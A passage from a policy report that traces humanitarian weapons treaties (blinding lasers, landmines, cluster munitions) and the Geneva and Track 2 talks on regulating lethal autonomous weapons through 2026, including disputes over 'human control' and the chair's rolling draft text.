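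Ann Peters (1996), who attended the conference for Human Rights Watch, describes the protocol in *Blinding Laser Weapons* as the first ban in more than a century on a specific weapon before its wide deployment. She also reports that less than three weeks after the protocol's adoption, a US Army legal memorandum argued that the parties had meant to forbid only mass blinding, not the blinding of individual soldiers. Perry rejected that reading the following May.

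The *Protocol on Blinding Laser Weapons* (1995) took effect on 30 July 1998, and 109 states have accepted it, according to its entry in the UN treaty collection. They include the United States, Russia and China, all of which had been researching blinding lasers in 1995, by the Red Cross's account in Ratnasabapathy (1995), *Blinding Laser Weapons Must Be Banned Now*.

States gave up little, because the protocol banned a narrow class of weapon and left other useful lasers legal. The rangefinder on the American Abrams tank, for instance, works at 1,064 nanometres, a wavelength that reaches the retina, so it could blind someone. It stayed legal because its makers designed it to measure distance, and the protocol bans only lasers designed to blind. The change in US policy then removed the one open objection, which could have blocked the text under the consensus rule.

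Doswald-Beck and Peters both worked for organisations that had campaigned for the ban, so they may overstate the campaign's influence. Lodal's remark suggests that the campaign succeeded partly because the Pentagon found, when it examined the question, that it did not need the weapon. Armies relied on landmines, however, and the Vienna conference that agreed on lasers ended in deadlock on mines.

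### Ottawa and Oslo

The parties to the weapons convention met again in Geneva and adopted stricter rules on mines in May 1996, but these fell well short of the complete ban that the International Campaign to Ban Landmines wanted. That October Canada's foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, hosted a conference in Ottawa with 50 states and 24 observers. At its close he invited governments to return in fourteen months to sign a finished treaty, as Global Rift's *The Ottawa Treaty at 29* (2026) recounts. Campaigners and the Red Cross worked with a group of small and middle-sized powers that already agreed on the aim, and they deliberately bypassed the UN's disarmament bodies, which required consensus.

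Governments adopted the Mine Ban Treaty in Oslo on 18 September 1997, and 122 countries signed it in Ottawa on 3 and 4 December. Its members promise "never under any circumstances" to use, make, stockpile or transfer anti-personnel mines. They have four years to destroy their stocks and ten to clear their mined land, and they cannot exempt themselves from any clause.

Norway led a similar effort on cluster munitions, which scatter many bomblets over a wide area and leave unexploded ones behind. This effort also grew out of frustration with consensus talks. States adopted the Convention on Cluster Munitions on 30 May 2008 and signed it that December, according to Humanity & Inclusion's *2026 Monitor Warns of Growing Threats to Cluster Munition Ban* (2026).

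Human Rights Watch's *An Agenda for Action* (2022) attributes the success of the landmine and cluster munition negotiations to a common purpose among the participants, decisions by vote, firm deadlines and wide participation. The group wants states to negotiate a treaty on autonomous weapons in the same way. However, a common purpose is easier to find when the governments that disagree don't take part. The landmine and cluster munition treaties have more members than the laser protocol, according to figures in ABC News' *Global land mine casualties hit a 5-year high* (2026) and the Convention on Cluster Munitions' *Draft Review Document on the implementation of the Lausanne Action Plan* (2026), but the three biggest military powers have joined neither.

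| Treaty | Adopted | In force | Parties | United States, Russia and China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blinding-laser protocol | October 1995, inside the weapons convention | July 1998 | 109 | All three are parties |
| Mine Ban Treaty (Ottawa) | September 1997, outside it | March 1999 | 162 | None |
| Convention on Cluster Munitions (Oslo) | May 2008, outside it | August 2010 | 112, and 12 more have signed | None |

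India, Pakistan, Iran, North Korea and South Korea have joined neither the landmine treaty nor the cluster munitions treaty. Several NATO members, including Greece, Poland, Romania and Türkiye, never joined the cluster munitions treaty.

### Did states outside the treaties change their conduct?

The landmine and cluster munitions treaties changed what their members did. According to *Landmine Monitor* (2025), the landmine campaign's yearly survey, 94 parties to the mine treaty have destroyed more than 55 million mines. Parties to the cluster munitions treaty have destroyed nearly 1.5 million munitions holding 179 million bomblets. Human Rights Watch's *Cluster Munitions* (2026) found no confirmed use by any party since 2008.

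Supporters also say the treaties made the weapons shameful and so restrained countries that never joined. The evidence for this is strongest on trade and production. Human Rights Watch (2024) credited the mine treaty with a drop in production and a "virtual end" to transfers. In 2025 Landmine Monitor listed only twelve countries outside the treaty as producers or possible producers, and the United States was not among them. Only four of the twelve (India, Myanmar, Russia and South Korea) seemed to be actively making or developing mines.

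It is harder to show that the mine ban treaty caused this restraint. The United States stopped exporting anti-personnel mines in 1992, five years before the treaty, and both may have come from the same public revulsion at the harm mines did to civilians. Global Issues' *Ukraine records highest toll from cluster munitions for third year running* (2025) reports that all ten countries that used cluster munitions in the cluster treaty's first fifteen years were outside it. This record has a similar weakness as evidence of the treaty's effect, since governments that expected to need the weapon could stay out.

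China's behaviour towards the cluster munitions treaty shows that a state can publicly support a treaty without giving up the weapons it bans. China has attended the members' meetings as an observer, as Russia has, and it regularly votes for the yearly UN resolution backing the treaty. In 2025 that resolution passed by 138 votes to 2, with 35 abstentions. Yet China is still one of the 18 non-members that produce cluster munitions or reserve the right to, and Human Rights Watch found recent evidence of Chinese production.

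### Ukraine and the withdrawals since 2025

Russia has used anti-personnel mines extensively in Ukraine since it invaded in February 2022. Both countries have fired cluster munitions. The United States announced at least seven transfers of cluster munitions to Ukraine between July 2023 and October 2024, according to JURIST's *Human Rights Watch calls on nations to strengthen cluster munitions ban*. In November and December 2024 it also announced two transfers of anti-personnel mines, apparently ending its 32-year moratorium on exporting them. In 2026 the United States and Türkiye disclosed plans to send Ukraine more cluster munitions.

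Ukraine is a party to the mine treaty, but it has told the United Nations that it is suspending the treaty during the war, which the treaty does not allow. Landmine Monitor's 2026 edition found that Ukrainian forces had used mines. Fighting elsewhere has also weakened the restraint on cluster munitions. Thailand and Iran, which are not parties to the cluster munitions treaty, have both used them, Thailand against Cambodia in 2025 and Iran repeatedly against Israel in 2026.

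Some countries have since left these treaties. Lithuania quit the cluster munitions treaty on 6 March 2025, the first country to withdraw from a treaty banning an entire class of weapons on humanitarian grounds. Members of the treaty said they feared this would set a precedent. Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania then left the mine treaty on 27 December 2025, according to MAG, a British mine-clearance charity. Finland followed on 10 January 2026 and Poland on 20 February. All five cited the threat from Russia. Reuters reported in *Finland notifies UN of withdrawal from landmine ban treaty* (2025) that Lithuania and Finland were preparing to produce mines again.

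These departures matter despite being few, because the five states that left expect they might have to fight a hostile army at the border, a threat most members don't face. The mine treaty still has 162 members, and Lebanon, the Marshall Islands and Tonga have joined recently. The five had joined when Europe seemed safer. Lithuania ratified the treaty in 2003, Estonia and Latvia acceded in 2004 and 2005, and Finland ratified it in 2012 (Delval and Rogers, *Legality and Reality*, 2026). These governments accepted the ban until they thought they needed the weapon and saw Russia, which had never accepted the ban, using it nearby.

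Most of the victims are still civilians. Mines and other explosive remnants killed or injured at least 6,929 people in 2025, the most since 2020, and cluster munitions killed or injured at least 1,063. Most of the mine casualties were in countries with recent or continuing wars. Myanmar, which never joined the mine treaty, had the most. The totals do not show that the treaties failed, because nobody knows how many more people the 55 million destroyed mines would have hurt.

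### Applying the precedents to software

Mines, bomblets and laser rifles are physical objects that people can count, photograph and destroy, but the difference between a remotely guided drone and an autonomous one may be a few lines of code. A government could delete that code but keep a copy, then restore the function overnight with an update. Landmine Monitor can often establish who laid a minefield, but investigators examining a drone's wreckage might not be able to tell whether a person or a program had picked its target. That would make it harder to compile the kind of public record of victims and users on which the landmine campaign built its case.

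A rangefinder and a blinding weapon can use much the same beam, so governments based the laser protocol's ban on what a device was designed to do. The expert group's description of autonomous weapons depends instead on what a system can do. A government could not easily avoid a ban based on that description by giving a weapon a harmless label. But the description also covers many systems that armed forces value, so such a ban would require them to give up far more than the laser ban did.

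A rule about conduct might suit software better than a rule about objects. In 1994 and 1995 the ICRC proposed to outlaw blinding as a method of warfare, whatever the device, but several governments would accept only a ban on a particular weapon. The equivalent for autonomous weapons would be a duty on commanders, for example to limit where and for how long a system may search for targets. This duty would apply whatever a drone's software could do, but outsiders would still struggle to check compliance. The laser protocol has no inspections, and governments could tolerate that because an adversary who cheated would gain little. They have much more reason to worry about an adversary who secretly removes human control from thousands of drones.

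Autonomous weapons differ from blinding lasers most in their military value. The Pentagon found no requirement for blinding lasers, whereas in Geneva in July 2022 Russia, India and the United States argued that autonomous weapons could reduce civilian casualties, and Russia praised their other advantages. The laser precedent therefore seems to fit only narrow categories of weapon that no major army much wants. The Ottawa model does not need the major powers' consent and could produce a broader treaty sooner. But its members would have to obey the treaty even when facing opponents who had not joined, and five of Russia's neighbours have just declined to do that with mines.

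## The Geneva talks on autonomous weapons, 2012 to early 2026

The campaign for a treaty on autonomous weapons began with Human Rights Watch, which had already campaigned against blinding lasers. On 19 November 2012 it and Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic published *Losing Humanity* (Human Rights Watch, 2012), a 50-page report that called for a treaty to prohibit the development, production and use of fully autonomous weapons. They wrote that no such weapons existed yet and that many experts expected them in 20 to 30 years. Steve Goose, who directed Human Rights Watch's arms division, wanted governments to act early because once countries had invested in the technology, it would "become harder to persuade them to give it up".

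The two organisations said robots would be unable to tell soldiers from civilians adequately, or to judge whether an attack would cause excessive civilian harm. Better engineering might weaken that case, but their other arguments depended less on what machines could do. They argued that an autocrat could turn robots on his own people because robots have no compassion, and that leaders who risk fewer of their own soldiers may go to war more readily. They also said a court would struggle to hold the commander, the programmer or the manufacturer responsible for an unlawful killing.

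Two days later the US Defense Department issued Directive 3000.09, its policy on autonomy in weapons. The Lieber Institute's *Human Responsibility Retained* (2026) explains that, under the directive, commanders and operators must be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The directive also requires realistic testing and legal reviews, but it does not ban autonomous weapons, and it binds only American forces. The Pentagon can rewrite it, as it did in 2023. In June 2026, according to Just Security, the president gave the Pentagon 90 days to do so again.

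Christof Heyns, the UN's special rapporteur on extrajudicial executions, brought the subject to governments. In his *Report of the Special Rapporteur on extrajudicial, summary or arbitrary executions* (2013), he noted that the Pentagon and Human Rights Watch had endorsed the same definition of autonomous weapons, which mentioned selecting and engaging targets but not identifying them. At that point the two sides disagreed only on what to do about such weapons.

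Heyns distinguished weapons by the role people play. A person "in the loop" makes the decision to fire, as with the drones of the time. A person "on the loop" watches the machine and can override it. Heyns warned that this power may be of little use in practice, because a robot often decides in nanoseconds and its supervisor may not be able to see the information behind the decision. He acknowledged the argument that such weapons might save lives. He called for national moratoria and a high-level panel convened by the UN, not an immediate ban.

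Unofficial experts had some contact with this work. Heyns consulted experts in October 2012 and February 2013, and he spoke at a Pugwash workshop in Birmingham on 21 March 2013. His report is dated 9 April, so the workshop probably came too late to change it much.

States first debated the report at the UN Human Rights Council on 30 May 2013, according to Article 36's *States discuss UN expert report on 'lethal autonomous robotics'*. Angela Kane, then the UN's disarmament chief, recalls pressing member states to move the subject from the General Assembly's human rights committee to its disarmament committee. Sixteen countries in the disarmament committee supported taking it up under the weapons convention. Human Rights Watch's *Shaking the Foundations* records that 117 parties to the convention agreed in November to hold a meeting of experts the following May.

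The change of forum brought autonomous weapons before a body that includes all the major military powers, but it also gave each of them a veto. The convention deals with armed conflict, so the use of these weapons outside war, which Heyns had also examined, became a side issue.

### Informal meetings and the expert group, 2014 to 2019

The parties held informal meetings in 2014, 2015 and 2016. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots (2018), a coalition that Human Rights Watch helped to launch in April 2013, counted 87 states at the 2014 meeting, 90 in 2015 and 94 in 2016. VCDNP (2018), a disarmament research centre in Vienna, reports that 58 states had given their views by the end of the 2015 meeting, mostly in support of multilateral talks.

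At the Fifth Review Conference in December 2016, the parties replaced these meetings with the expert group, which first met in November 2017. Acheson reported in *Do killer robots dream of eating sheep?* (2017) that most states at that meeting wanted the group to continue with a mandate to achieve concrete outcomes, and that a majority saw a legally binding instrument as the best option.

By April 2018 the campaign counted 26 states in favour of a ban, including Austria, Brazil, Mexico, Pakistan and, with a large reservation, China. The United States, Russia, Israel, France and the United Kingdom had explicitly rejected a ban, but they were not trying to end the talks. Russia (2018) called the convention an appropriate forum because it struck "a reasonable balance between humanitarian concerns and legitimate defense interests of States".

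In 2019 the group adopted 11 Guiding Principles, which the United States helped to draft. They affirm that international humanitarian law applies in full to autonomous weapons and that people remain responsible for decisions to use them, since nobody can transfer accountability to a machine. Other principles cover legal reviews of new weapons, the risk of terrorists acquiring them, and the need not to hamper peaceful uses of the technology.

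The principles are not binding, and they mostly apply existing law to a new subject. Branka Marijan, a researcher at the Canadian institute Project Ploughshares, dismissed the talks' output as "watered-down principles based on voluntary compliance" in Peace Magazine's *Road Ahead on Autonomous Weapons* (2024). The principles did give later drafters some language that nobody had objected to. But the states had agreed only on human responsibility, not on human control, and a commander can bear responsibility for a weapon without being able to influence it after launch.

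### China's five criteria

On 13 April 2018 China's delegation announced its "desire to negotiate and conclude" a protocol banning the use of fully autonomous lethal weapons. It stressed that the ban would cover only use, so states could still develop and build the weapons. On the same day, the Chinese air force released details of a contest for fully autonomous drone swarms (Kania 2018, *China’s Strategic Ambiguity and Shifting Approach to Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems*).

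How much the ban would cover depended on China's definition. In a position paper submitted a few days earlier, China had listed five characteristics of a lethal autonomous weapon system:

- **Lethality:** it carries a payload that can kill.
- **Autonomy:** no human intervenes or exercises control at any point while it carries out its task.
- **Impossibility of termination:** once it has started, nobody can stop it.
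- **Indiscriminate effect:** it kills and maims regardless of conditions, scenarios and targets.
- **Evolution:** it learns from its surroundings and expands its own capabilities beyond what people expect.

Very few weapons would meet all five criteria. A loitering munition that searches an area for radar transmitters and dives on any it finds, without human approval, is lethal and autonomous. But it attacks only radars, so its effect is not indiscriminate, and if its software stays fixed during flight, it does not evolve. If its crew can call it off, it also fails the requirement that it be impossible to stop, so a manufacturer could take almost any weapon outside the definition by fitting an off switch.

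Armies have little reason to want a weapon that meets the five criteria, because it could attack its own side and nobody could stop it. Using it would already be illegal, since the law of war forbids indiscriminate attacks. Kania contrasts the list with the Chinese military's dictionary, which in 2011 defined an AI weapon as one that uses AI to pursue, distinguish and destroy enemy targets automatically. That definition would cover the loitering munition.

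China's *Working paper on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2022) made the cumulative test explicit. China called systems with all five characteristics "unacceptable" and suggested that states could consider prohibiting them through a treaty modelled on the blinding-laser protocol. The paper introduced the list with the words "include but not limited to", so a weapon might have to meet further conditions before the ban applied.

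China argued for a narrow definition, saying that the technology has many civilian and defensive uses and that a broader discussion would therefore raise more objections and make any agreement less likely. It also noted that a reconnaissance drone can be highly autonomous without raising humanitarian concerns.

On paper, China sets a strict standard for "acceptable" systems, which must always be under human control and which people must be able to suspend at any time. This is stricter than the United States has been willing to accept, but each country would decide for itself what measures to take. According to the Lieber Institute's *Human Oversight with Chinese Characteristics* (2026), China kept the five-part test through the 2025 sessions and said it would support a binding treaty only "when conditions are ripe".

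### Deadlock and rival drafts, 2021 to 2023

The Sixth Review Conference, in December 2021, gave the parties a chance to strengthen the expert group's mandate. The group had met the week before and agreed on no recommendations. At the conference, the Non-Aligned Movement, which represents more than 100 states, said there was an "urgent need" for a binding instrument, and Austria, New Zealand and South Africa called for negotiations. According to Human Rights Watch, Israel, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States were among the states that opposed a binding protocol, which was enough to prevent one.

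The parties settled on a mandate to "consider proposals and elaborate, by consensus, possible measures". Switzerland and 15 other states complained in a joint statement, saying governments should invoke consensus to protect their positions "responsibly and seldom, and only when all other avenues are exhausted".

Russia soon invoked the consensus rule in a dispute over procedure. When the expert group met in March 2022, the month after Russia invaded Ukraine, Russia refused to adopt the agenda, saying sanctions prevented its representatives from travelling to Geneva. The group spent two of its five days on the argument and the other three in closed, informal sessions with no procedural standing.

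In July Russia asked the group to state in its report that nobody had objected to the informal sessions, and that it had discussed substance on only two days. Russia and India also tried to stop non-governmental organisations from commenting on the draft report, and interrupted one while it was speaking. The United States and many other states defended the organisation, and the chair let it continue. Germany proposed that the group meet for 20 days in 2023, but Russia and a few others objected, and the group kept to two weeks.

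Human Rights Watch published this account to argue that states should leave the convention, and it covers Russia's reasons only briefly. Still, the episode illustrates how a state can use the consensus rule to slow talks without having to vote against a treaty.

Meanwhile, governments submitted competing drafts. Many of them used a two-tier approach, also known as two-track. They would ban some autonomous weapons and regulate the rest, for instance by limiting where and for how long a system may operate. Under this approach states can define autonomous weapons broadly without outlawing everything the definition covers. Italy argued in July 2022 that it preserved a human element without inhibiting technology. The drafts differed mainly over which systems to ban:

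| Proposal | Systems to ban | Rules for the rest |
|---|---|---|
| Eight states, draft protocol, July 2022 | Those that violate international humanitarian law or that designers intend for use outside meaningful human control | Human control, accountability, and measures against biased data and environmental harm |
| Seven European states, July 2022 | Those that completely lack human control | Compliance with the law, accountability and human control |
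| China, August 2022 | Those with all five characteristics | Each country's own measures |
| Fourteen or more states, including Argentina, Nigeria and the Philippines, draft protocol, 2023 | Those that cannot comply with the law | Strict human oversight |

The United States and several allies, including Australia, Canada, Japan, South Korea and the United Kingdom, proposed non-binding principles and good practices in 2022. In 2023 they proposed draft articles whose prohibitions were based on existing law. Russia opposed any new rules. No draft won consensus, so by 2023 the group had a growing number of national papers but no common text.

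### One draft for three years

In November 2023 the parties gave the group its first three-year mandate, to formulate the elements of an instrument "without prejudging its nature". Supporters of a treaty could treat the elements as a draft of one, while opponents could accept the work because it might still lead to a voluntary code. The mandate also allowed for "other possible measures". *IC LAWS UNGA Resolution 79/62*, a briefing that In den Bosch gave in New York in May 2025, called it "a carefully crafted formula".

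Under the yearly mandates, a state could block a passage it disliked by holding out until the last night of that year's talks. With the rolling text, the chair could reword the passage and bring it back six months later, and delegations argued over one draft instead of promoting their own.

In den Bosch described the text as his "best guess" at what a set of elements could look like. Delegates from Australia, Brazil, the Philippines and Switzerland helped him collect views between sessions. He divided the draft into five parts, called boxes, which covered the description of the weapons, the application of existing law, prohibitions and regulations, further measures such as testing, and accountability.

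The chair's team revised the draft repeatedly from November 2024, with major versions dated 12 May 2025, 18 December 2025 and 5 June 2026. The parties had asked the group to finish before the end of 2025 if possible, but it needed the third year.

### "Lethal" and "identify"

Delegates spent much of the session of 1 to 5 September 2025 debating two words in the description of the weapons. One was "lethal", which is in the group's mandate. China, India, Israel, Japan, Russia, South Korea, Ukraine and the United States insisted on it. Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, Norway, the Philippines, Switzerland and others wanted to drop it. They argued that the law of war does not classify weapons by lethality, that death is an effect of using a weapon, not a feature of its design, and that autonomous weapons can also injure people or destroy property.

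In *Make It or Break It*, Varella (2025) suspects that some of the states defending the word "lethal" wanted to prolong the debate or leave room for a narrow reading. She writes for Reaching Critical Will, a disarmament group that campaigns for a ban. The chair kept the word but removed much of its effect. Under the GGE on LAWS text of December 2025, a system still counts as a lethal autonomous weapon even if people can use it without killing anyone, for example to destroy equipment.

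The draft that states discussed in September described systems that can "select and engage" a target. A few delegations wanted to restore "identify" from earlier versions, but they understood the word differently. Some took it to mean recognising an object that matches a target profile, such as the shape and heat pattern of a tank, while others took it to mean creating the profile.

The ICRC warned that the description would exclude most of the weapons the group had been discussing if it required a system to create its own target profiles. Engineers normally supply these profiles in advance. The December text therefore restored "identify" but added that a system still counts if a human operator has set the parameters of the target. *GGE Informal Consultations Show Cautious Optimism and Remaining Concerns* (Acheson, 2026) reports that a few observers at an online consultation in January 2026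 doubted that this was enough.

Both arguments reflected a disagreement about the purpose of the description. France and several other states wanted it to be broad, because the treaty would not necessarily ban every system that fit it. But governments that own such systems had reason to be careful. Existing defensive weapons were among the controversial points, and the December text left open the "possible exclusion of certain types of systems". Austria warned that a poor definition, adopted only to reach consensus, could damage the discussions "for decades or even centuries". The United States replied that the group could achieve both quality and consensus.

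### Judgment or control

Most states want "meaningful human control", which would generally require a system's users to understand how it functions and be able to limit its effects to what they lawfully intend, according to Minor (2025) in *Code and Conflict*. The United States prefers "appropriate levels of human judgment", the phrase in its 2012 directive.

Requiring human judgment can lead to a different result from requiring human control. Suppose a commander studies an area, concludes that only enemy armour is there, and launches a drone that will attack any tank it finds within the next hour. The commander has exercised judgment. If a refugee convoy then enters the area and nobody can recall the drone, it is much less clear that anyone has control.

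According to the Lieber Institute, American delegates make three main arguments: existing law already requires human judgment on distinction, proportionality and precautions; a fixed standard could put American forces at a disadvantage against opponents who ignore it; and people remain accountable throughout a weapon's life, whatever the machine does. They add that the right amount of human involvement varies. A system that shoots down incoming drones may need less than a loitering munition over a city, because a person approving each shot would be too slow.

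The American complaint that "meaningful human control" is undefined is fair, but "appropriate", the word in the Pentagon's directive, is no more precise, and the Lieber Institute notes that the Pentagon left it flexible on purpose. The practical difference is that the Pentagon interprets its own directive, whereas other governments could dispute an American interpretation of a treaty standard.

The war in Gaza raises a problem for both sides. From October 2023, an Israeli system called Lavender generated tens of thousands of potential human targets. Operators reportedly spent about twenty seconds on each before approving a strike, even though the system's reported error rate was 10 percent. Lavender only proposed targets, so it was not an autonomous weapon. A person approved every strike, but that approval seems to have provided little protection. A treaty that merely required a human decision,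 under either name, could allow the same kind of approval.

In den Bosch asked delegates whether it counts as human intervention if an operator takes the device out of its box. He answered "Probably not", but the group still had to decide where to draw the line. In May 2025 he proposed the phrase "context-appropriate human judgement and control", which combined a noun from each side with an adjective close to the American "appropriate".

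In the GGE on LAWS text of December 2025, such judgement and control "is needed" to ensure that the use of these weapons complies with international law. States should ensure it through measures that include the following:

- operating the weapons under a responsible chain of command, with a person assessing the legal obligations;
- limiting the types of target, the duration, the area and the number of attacks a system can make by itself;
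- preventing the system from significantly changing its mission parameters without human intervention, including through machine learning in real time;
- making sure that someone can deactivate the system in time, or that it can destroy or disable itself;
- confining the weapons to a defined perimeter and to military objects.

These measures would constrain a commander more than the choice between "judgment" and "control" would. Under the limits on time and area, for instance, the drone in the example above might have to stop searching before the convoy arrived. However, the text introduces the measures with "should", which makes them recommendations in a document of this kind.

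The chair had also moved the phrase from the box on existing law to the box on rules specific to these weapons. This seems to have made it easier for states to accept the phrase without conceding that current law already requires human control. But at the session of 2 to 6 March 2026, the United States delegation refused the term "human control" and proposed "good faith human judgement and care" instead, according to Varella (2026), in *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 2*. Many delegations objected that this would not protect civilians. Pakistan argued that safeguards should be judged by whether they can meet the challenges of this century, regardless of whether the words already appear in the law of war.

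By late August the draft required "human judgment and control with regard to LAWS", as Just Security reports, but specified that this "does not imply constant direct human control". States would decide how much was necessary based on factors such as the operational context and the weapon's capabilities. The majority had kept the word "control", but the text ruled out its most demanding interpretation. Even this wording still lacked consensus when the group's last session opened.

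### What the rolling text would ban

The rolling text followed the two-tier approach, but its list of banned conduct was cautious. The December 2025 version would ban the use of autonomous weapons that are inherently indiscriminate, cause unnecessary suffering, or otherwise cannot be used lawfully. It would also ban directing autonomous weapons at civilians. All this is already illegal with any weapon. The text is more specific when it bans systems whose effects the user cannot anticipate and limit, as the law requires in the circumstances. This could rule out a weapon that keeps learning after launch, if nobody can predict what it will attack.

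Human Rights Watch's *Statement to CCW GGE Consultation on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2026) identified two gaps in the text. It required human judgement and control but did not make clear that systems inherently lacking them are prohibited. It also contained no ban on autonomous weapons that target people, which campaigners consider an affront to human dignity and prone to algorithmic bias. The ICRC said in March 2026 that, as well as restating the law, the text should clarify how existing rules apply to these weapons and add specific measures.

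Observers also criticized an exception in the rolling text that would let states keep or acquire small numbers of prohibited systems for training and for developing countermeasures. In den Bosch said he had taken the exception from the cluster munitions treaty. Critics answered that the treaty also requires its members to report on what they keep, a requirement the rolling text left out. They also wanted the text to require legal reviews, testing and training rather than only recommend them.

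A stronger list of prohibitions would probably have made consensus on the text impossible. A growing number of the states that wanted a treaty concluded that the modest draft was still worth negotiating from. In September 2025, 42 states, 39 of them parties to the convention, declared that they were ready to negotiate on the basis of the rolling text. Brazil, Ireland, Norway and Switzerland drafted the statement, and France, which had rejected a ban in 2018, joined it. The United States, Russia, China, India, Israel and the United Kingdom did not join.

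During the March 2026 session, the number of supporters rose to more than 70 after a group of African states and others joined. Stop Killer Robots (2026) counted 66 of the convention's parties among them by August, just over half the total. The expert group could not turn that support into a mandate. In den Bosch told delegates, according to a United Nations transcript of the session, that he would not include recommendations on what should follow the group's work. The question of negotiations would go to the Review Conference in November, where the consensus rule also applied.

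## Unofficial talks on military AI, 2017 to 2024

While diplomats in Geneva argued about the terms "lethal" and "control", several groups of experts privately discussed the same weapons. A panel in Berlin set out to help the UN expert group in Geneva directly. The other main dialogues were between Americans and Chinese, who talked less about a treaty than about how a faulty AI system might start a war that neither country wanted.

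### The Berlin panel

The International Panel on the Regulation of Autonomous Weapons (iPRAW) began work in March 2017, eight months before the expert group's first session. The German Institute for International and Security Affairs (SWP) in Berlin and the Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory organised it, and the German foreign ministry funded it. Its mission, according to iPRAW's *Focus on Computational Methods in the Context of LAWS* (2017), was to give the expert group "an independent source of information and consultation".

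The panel had 20 members in November 2017, including researchers from the United States, Israel, India, South Korea, Russia and China. They planned seven meetings in Berlin over two years, each lasting two and a half days. They spoke under the Chatham House Rule, which lets participants use what they hear but not reveal who said it, and they published the recommendations they could agree on.

The 2017 report explains how errors can build up when a force uses several programs in a row to find, select and attack a target. Each program uses the previous one's output, so an early mistake may carry through to the strike. The members also pointed out that a commander needs a weapon to behave predictably, but an enemy who can predict its behaviour can trick it. They recommended that any regulation require commanders to think through what they are committing a system to do, set limits on the system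 and its mission, and supervise it while it runs.

iPRAW took its work to Geneva. One member presented a report at a side event during the expert group's April 2018 session, according to Digital Watch's *The human role in LAWS* (2018), and the panel addressed its *Concluding Report* (2018) to the group. In 2019 the panel's speaker asked delegates to compare two weapons. One shoots down incoming munitions, and the other also fires back at their source. Both select and engage targets without human intervention, but good design and supervision could provide enough human control over the first. With the second, someone who understands the situation at the source must make a legal judgement before the weapon fires back.

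iPRAW therefore urged states to spend less effort on separating autonomy from automation and to describe minimum requirements for human control. The speaker added that "inaction is not a viable option" and that national weapon reviews would not be enough.

The limits on time, area and targets in the later rolling text resemble this advice. But several governments proposed similar limits, so nobody can attribute them to the panel. The later work of people involved in the panel is easier to trace. Robin Geiss, a law professor on the panel in 2017, now directs UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, as Yang reports in the South China Morning Post. In a 2019 paper for SWP, two of the panel's leading researchers also offered its studies to the German government as a starting point for a national position.

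The panel was only partly a Track 2 dialogue. Its members came from rival states and spoke in confidence, but they advised a UN body, and only one was from Russia and one from China.

### The Brookings-Tsinghua dialogue

In July 2019, Tsinghua University hosted a forum with a session on AI. Afterwards, people from the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, proposed a dialogue on AI and national security to Fu Ying, a former deputy foreign minister who chaired the university's Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS). The first round took place in Beijing on 23 October 2019, according to CISS. Fu led the early rounds with John Allen, a retired US Marine Corps general who was then president of Brookings.

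Chris Meserole, who helped start the dialogue for Brookings, explained its founders' reasons in Brookings' *How Will Artificial Intelligence Impact Security Relations* (2025). People in both capitals were talking about an AI arms race, but the two sides had almost no channel for discussing it. The founders also believed constructive nuclear norms had first emerged between two powers and then spread, and they hoped AI norms might do the same.

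According to Brookings' *Laying the groundwork for US-China AI dialogue*, two private bodies, the Berggruen Institute and the Minderoo Foundation, funded the meetings, which usually took place in neutral countries. The teams met about twice a year, by video during the pandemic, and had held 11 rounds by January 2025. By then Colin Kahl, the Pentagon's policy chief under President Biden, led the American delegation.

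CISS's *The China-U.S. Track II Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence and International Security* (2024) names 17 people on the Chinese team. They include two retired senior colonels who had taught or done research at the National Defense University, as well as specialists in law, computing and international relations. The list ends with "a few important team members who prefer not to be identified".

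In the early rounds, each team sent the other memos on how it understood a subject. Meserole thought the memos on how AI systems fail were the most useful. If American officials believe their Chinese counterparts do not know how unreliable a system can be, they will expect China to field it without safeguards, and may rush to field their own systems to keep up. A Chinese memo that describes the failures accurately gives them less reason to rush. However, it shows only what the scholars know, and the Chinese military might still field the system.

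The teams also worked through imaginary crises, many of them designed by Jacquelyn Schneider of the Hoover Institution. She began with short hypothetical cases and later ran games in which Americans and Chinese played on the same team. She wrote each accident so that either country could have caused it, which meant nobody had to defend their own government. The two sides took turns choosing the scenarios, and their choices showed what they feared most.

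*Opportunities in Dialogues Regarding AI* (Xiao and Zhu, 2024) reports that the talks used scenarios to make up for a shortage of real cases of military AI. The scenarios covered autonomous weapons, systems in space and the deep ocean, and large AI models that advise commanders in battle. Lu Chuanying, a Chinese participant, recalled that nobody in the discussions wanted events to get out of control and that almost everyone stressed keeping a human in the loop.

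The teams kept their findings confidential for 14 months. Fu and Allen (2020) described the first three rounds in *Together, The U.S. And China Can Reduce The Risks From AI*. They reported that the teams agreed that the use of AI-enabled weapons should comply with the principles of distinction and proportionality, and that the weapons should operate under "appropriate human oversight or control". The word "or" let the teams leave open the dispute over control that has divided states in Geneva. The Chinese experts proposed grading weapons on five levels, from semi-automated to fully automated. The teams also asked whether some targets, places or kinds of training data should be off limits to AI-enabled weapons, but Allen listed no such limit among the points of agreement.

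The participants soon found that they were using the same words to mean different things. CISS proposed 64 terms for a glossary and Brookings proposed 42. A joint working group agreed on how to interpret 25. Xiao Qian, the deputy director of CISS, took encouragement from a glossary of nuclear terms that the five official nuclear powers had published in 2022 after ten years of difficult discussions.

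The first six AI terms that the teams discussed included "autonomous weapons systems", "lethality" and "human-machine interaction", all of which were disputed in Geneva. The teams compared the definitions that their governments' agencies had published, rather than writing a common definition for each term, and released the results in August 2024. They still disagreed about how to distinguish autonomy from intelligence.

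Dong Ting, a CISS fellow in the working group, said its members wanted to learn why the two sides understood phrases like "meaningful human control" differently. Knowing why is useful to negotiators even when the difference remains. For example, an American who did not know China's five criteria might think a Chinese promise to give up "unacceptable" autonomous weapons covered far more than it would.

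Xiao and Zhu write that the two think tanks invited official observers and sent summary reports to government departments. They do not name the departments or say what officials did with the reports.

### The code of conduct and the Thailand meeting

The Centre for Humanitarian Dialogue, a mediation organisation based in Geneva, convened another group of Chinese, American and international experts. The group included academics and former officials with backgrounds in the military, diplomacy, intelligence, weapons design and law. Its international delegation came from Europe and Latin America, and some of the group had taken part in the Geneva talks on autonomous weapons. The Centre wanted them to "break away from public positions" and look for limits they could agree on before AI-enabled military systems became too common to restrict. After two years of consultation, they produced a draft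 code of conduct for such systems in 2021.

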